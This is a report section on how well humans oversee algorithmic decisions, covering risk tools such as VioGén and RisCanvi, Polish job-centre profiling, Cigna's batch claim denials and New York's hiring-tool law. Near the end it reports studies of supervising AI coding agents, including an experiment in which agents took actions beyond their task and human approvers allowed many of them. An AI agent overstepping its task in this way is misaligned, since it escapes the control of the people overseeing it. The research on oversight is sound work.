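VioGén raises the same difficulty. The Star reports that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had received one of these two ratings. This is strong evidence that the ratings can be dangerously wrong, but weaker evidence about how well officers oversee them. To judge that, we would need to know in how many of the 55 cases an officer had information that should have led to a higher rating. The officers' successes are also hard to see in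 the data. If an officer raises a rating and the added protection keeps the woman's former partner away, the higher rating will look unnecessary.

The American study *Risk Assessment Overrides* compared overrides with outcomes. It examined officers who supervise offenders and can replace a tool's risk category with their own. According to the study's subtitle, the overrides did not improve prediction.

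Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges, who decide whether a defendant stays in jail before trial. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that the other 10% did better, apparently because they made better use of information the algorithm lacked. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls this suggestive because the study covered only 62 judges. The better group would be about six people. Still, these are real decisions, and they show that the difference between recruiters D and E is not just hypothetical.

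### Staff who can change the score without overriding it

Override counts also miss what staff do before the system produces an output. In Poland, clerks asked unemployed people questions, such as what their main obstacle to finding work was, and then chose one of 22 set answers. AlgorithmWatch reports that some decisions were adjusted to meet the unemployed person's expectations. A clerk who wanted someone to get more help could choose a different answer and then accept the result, which the statistics would show as agreement.

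Police officers using VioGén have a similar opportunity, because to fill in the form they have to judge, for example, whether a man is excessively jealous. The low override rates may therefore understate human influence in both systems. This influence is not good oversight, since nobody can review a correction that looks like an ordinary answer. At the employer with a CV ranker, a recruiter could similarly rewrite the job description until a favoured applicant rises to the top. Nobody would notice unless the log recorded changes to the inputs.

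### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Review times can reveal more than override rates because they limit how much a reviewer can have read. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the US health insurer Cigna with The Capitol Forum and obtained internal records. These showed that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

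The system, called PXDX, checked the patient's diagnosis against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the test or procedure acceptable. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor for refusal. Former employees said that the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One described signing 50 in ten seconds. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

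The average of 1.2 seconds depends on how Cigna measured time, but the number of refusals supports a similar conclusion. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Even if this doctor had worked 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, he or she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that its doctors refused claims without examining them, but would not give details. It also said the reviews came after treatment, so they did not keep anyone from getting care. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved, so the records do not show an override rate or the share of claims refused.

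The speed also does not prove that the refusals were wrong, because a simple list can be right most of the time and some of the tests may have been unnecessary. Appeals would not show whether the refusals were wrong either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who appealed was a physician whose plan had refused to pay USD 350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

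The records also show that the company's doctors received a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had handled. Nothing in the reporting suggests that it counted wrongful refusals. A doctor who opened files would have looked slow, and the extra work would have defeated the system's purpose of avoiding reviews that cost more than the claims. An employer that counts only how many applications a recruiter closes each day gives the recruiter the same reason not to read them.

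### When disagreeing takes more work

Some organisations make it easier to accept an output than to reject it. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend actions in immigration enforcement cases. In November 2024, the *Guardian* reported on training material that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained through freedom of information requests. According to the material, officials had to explain a rejection in writing, but could accept a recommendation by clicking a button and confirming that other records were up to date. The Home Office said that a person reviewed every recommendation. The rate at which officials reject IPIC's recommendations does not appear to be public, so the effect of this design is unknown.

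Martínez Cristóbal reports that Spanish police officers also have to write an additional report if they depart from a VioGén rating, and he considers this one reason why they rarely do. He describes a "defensive" administration, in which officials can blame the protocol for a bad outcome if they followed the algorithm, but take the blame personally if they departed from it. He bases this argument on legal and organisational literature, not interviews with officers, but it matches what Polish clerks reported about their supervisors.

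Abolishing the written reasons would be a mistake, because they are among the few records that show what a reviewer considered. An organisation could instead ask for a short reason in a random tenth of the cases where the reviewer agrees with the system. Reviewers would not know in advance which cases these were, so they could no longer reliably avoid writing by agreeing.

An override can also fail because other people keep using the original score. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reports of several cases in which RisCanvi gave a prisoner a high score and prison staff lowered it, giving reasons. Prosecutors then used the original score to argue against parole. In the statistics, these cases count as successful human interventions. The employer could have the same problem if a recruiter invites the applicant in 150th place to an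 interview and the interviewing manager still sees a score of 0.41 at the top of the file.

### How people supervise AI agents at work

The most detailed public figures on how people supervise AI agents come from Anthropic, which sells the programming agent Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it work without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

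These users seem to have moved from taking part in decisions, by approving each step, to overseeing them, by watching and stepping in. The increase in interruptions suggests that this is not just laziness, although the figures do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Oversight is also easier in software, because a programmer can test the code and undo a change, while a recruiter cannot easily take back a rejection that an agent has sent.

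Approval prompts do not reliably stop an agent from going beyond its task. In an August 2026 experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who had to approve an agent's actions allowed 96 of the 238 that went beyond its task, or 40%. Those who had written their own rules for the agent in advance allowed 133 of the 199 such actions that still reached them, or 67%. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests a risk in proposals to move oversight to before the agent acts, since people may relax once they have written the rules.

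### Notices to job applicants in New York

The first large-scale test of a duty to tell applicants about hiring software was in New York City, which has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have them audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

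The researchers do not conclude that the other employers broke the law. An employer that publishes nothing might not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is not covered. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer can therefore publish nothing on the grounds that its recruiters give the score little weight, and an outsider cannot check that claim. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the level that the four-fifths rule treats as acceptable. Perhaps most of the tools were fair, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

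A December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools, but that count is a poor measure of applicants' satisfaction. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right department, and applicants who never receive a notice have no reason to call.

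The AI Act closes part of this gap, because an EU employer cannot avoid the notice under Article 26(11) by saying that its recruiters make the decisions. But an outsider who finds no notice in a job advertisement in 2028 will, much like the students in New York, be unable to tell whether the employer uses no ranker, uses an old one that is exempt, or is breaking the law. Counting notices will not resolve this unless an authority can also find out what software the employers have.

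### What people learn about their scores

Fewer studies examine what people receive when they ask for an explanation. In a 2022 study of the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions, Jacob Dexe, Ulrik Franke and colleagues recruited insurance customers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to ask 26 insurers how they set premiums. The researchers found shortcomings and omissions in the answers, and noticed that companies could interpret the duty differently depending on the language version of the GDPR.

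The study covered about five insurers per country, too few to rank the countries. Arguably, calculating a premium is not always a solely automated decision with significant effects, so an incomplete answer was not necessarily unlawful. The requests predate the 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, which set a clearer standard. Sending the same requests again would be an easy way to find out whether the judgment has changed what companies tell people.

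Many people affected by the public systems described above knew little about them. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that 35% of women knew their risk score. Eticas warned that the sample was not representative, according to a text reproduced by the AI Incident Database, so the percentage should not be applied to all women in the system. A woman who does not know that the police consider her risk low cannot tell them what the questionnaire missed. Eticas also audited RisCanvi and concluded that it was "not known by those whom it impacts the most", the prisoners.

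Unemployed people in Poland had no right to learn how the system had profiled them. Panoptykon Foundation used freedom of information law and went to court, and eventually published the interview questions and scoring rules. AlgorithmWatch reports that this helped people understand the system, though it also let some of them manipulate their results. Panoptykon's persistence probably did more for them than thousands of individual requests would have, but this route works only against public bodies, and it can fail even there. Eticas offered to audit VioGén from the inside free of charge, and after the offer came to nothing, it began an external audit in 2021 (Eticas, 2024).

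### Comparison with the experiments

Staff who use AI systems at work appear to accept far more advice than participants in experiments do. Polish clerks kept about 99% of their system's results. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people usually kept their own wrong answers when the AI was right. *Man and machine* cites an experiment in which advice changed participants' predictions in 7% of cases.

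The figures from experiments and job centres measure different things, however. Experimenters usually record what people think before they see the advice, then count how often they change their minds. A job centre records only whether the clerk kept the computer's result. If clerks would have chosen the same group as the computer in 97% of cases anyway, keeping its result in 99% means that it changed their decision in only 2%. If they would have agreed in only 70%, it changed 29%. No agency discussed here has published how often staff would have agreed anyway, though it could estimate this by having them judge a sample of cases before they see the output.

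American judges differ from the European pattern in that they override recommendations more often than clerks do. *Man and machine* reports that judges in one trial followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and that several other studies found frequent overrides. Judges are independent and don't receive monthly scorecards. They also hear from both sides, so they often have information that the tool lacks. Either difference could explain the more frequent overrides. But independence doesn't guarantee that overrides are fair. In one study of sentencing, the defendant's race helped to predict when judges departed from the advice, which is consistent with Green and Chen's experiment.

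Field and laboratory results, including the study of bail judges and the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, also suggest that human review often fails to improve on a system's predictions. The system's advice can still help the people who receive it. In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), participants, including professionals, predicted more accurately with a version of RisCanvi than without it. Some of the agreement with RisCanvi in Catalan prisons may therefore be sensible.

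High agreement can reflect a good system, a passive reviewer or pressure from managers. In Poland, practice depended on the local culture, whereas similar offices should have overridden the system about equally often if it had simply been right. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres considered the profiling useless in their daily work. Automation bias alone does not easily explain why clerks who had no faith in the tool still accepted nearly all its results. Pressure and lack of time are better explanations.

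Workload seems to matter in Spain too. According to the text in the AI Incident Database, officers raised VioGén ratings even less often when they felt overworked. In the laboratory, time pressure did not make pathologists give in to wrong advice more often. But the pathologists were under pressure for only one session, while police officers who write an extra report still face their backlog the next day.
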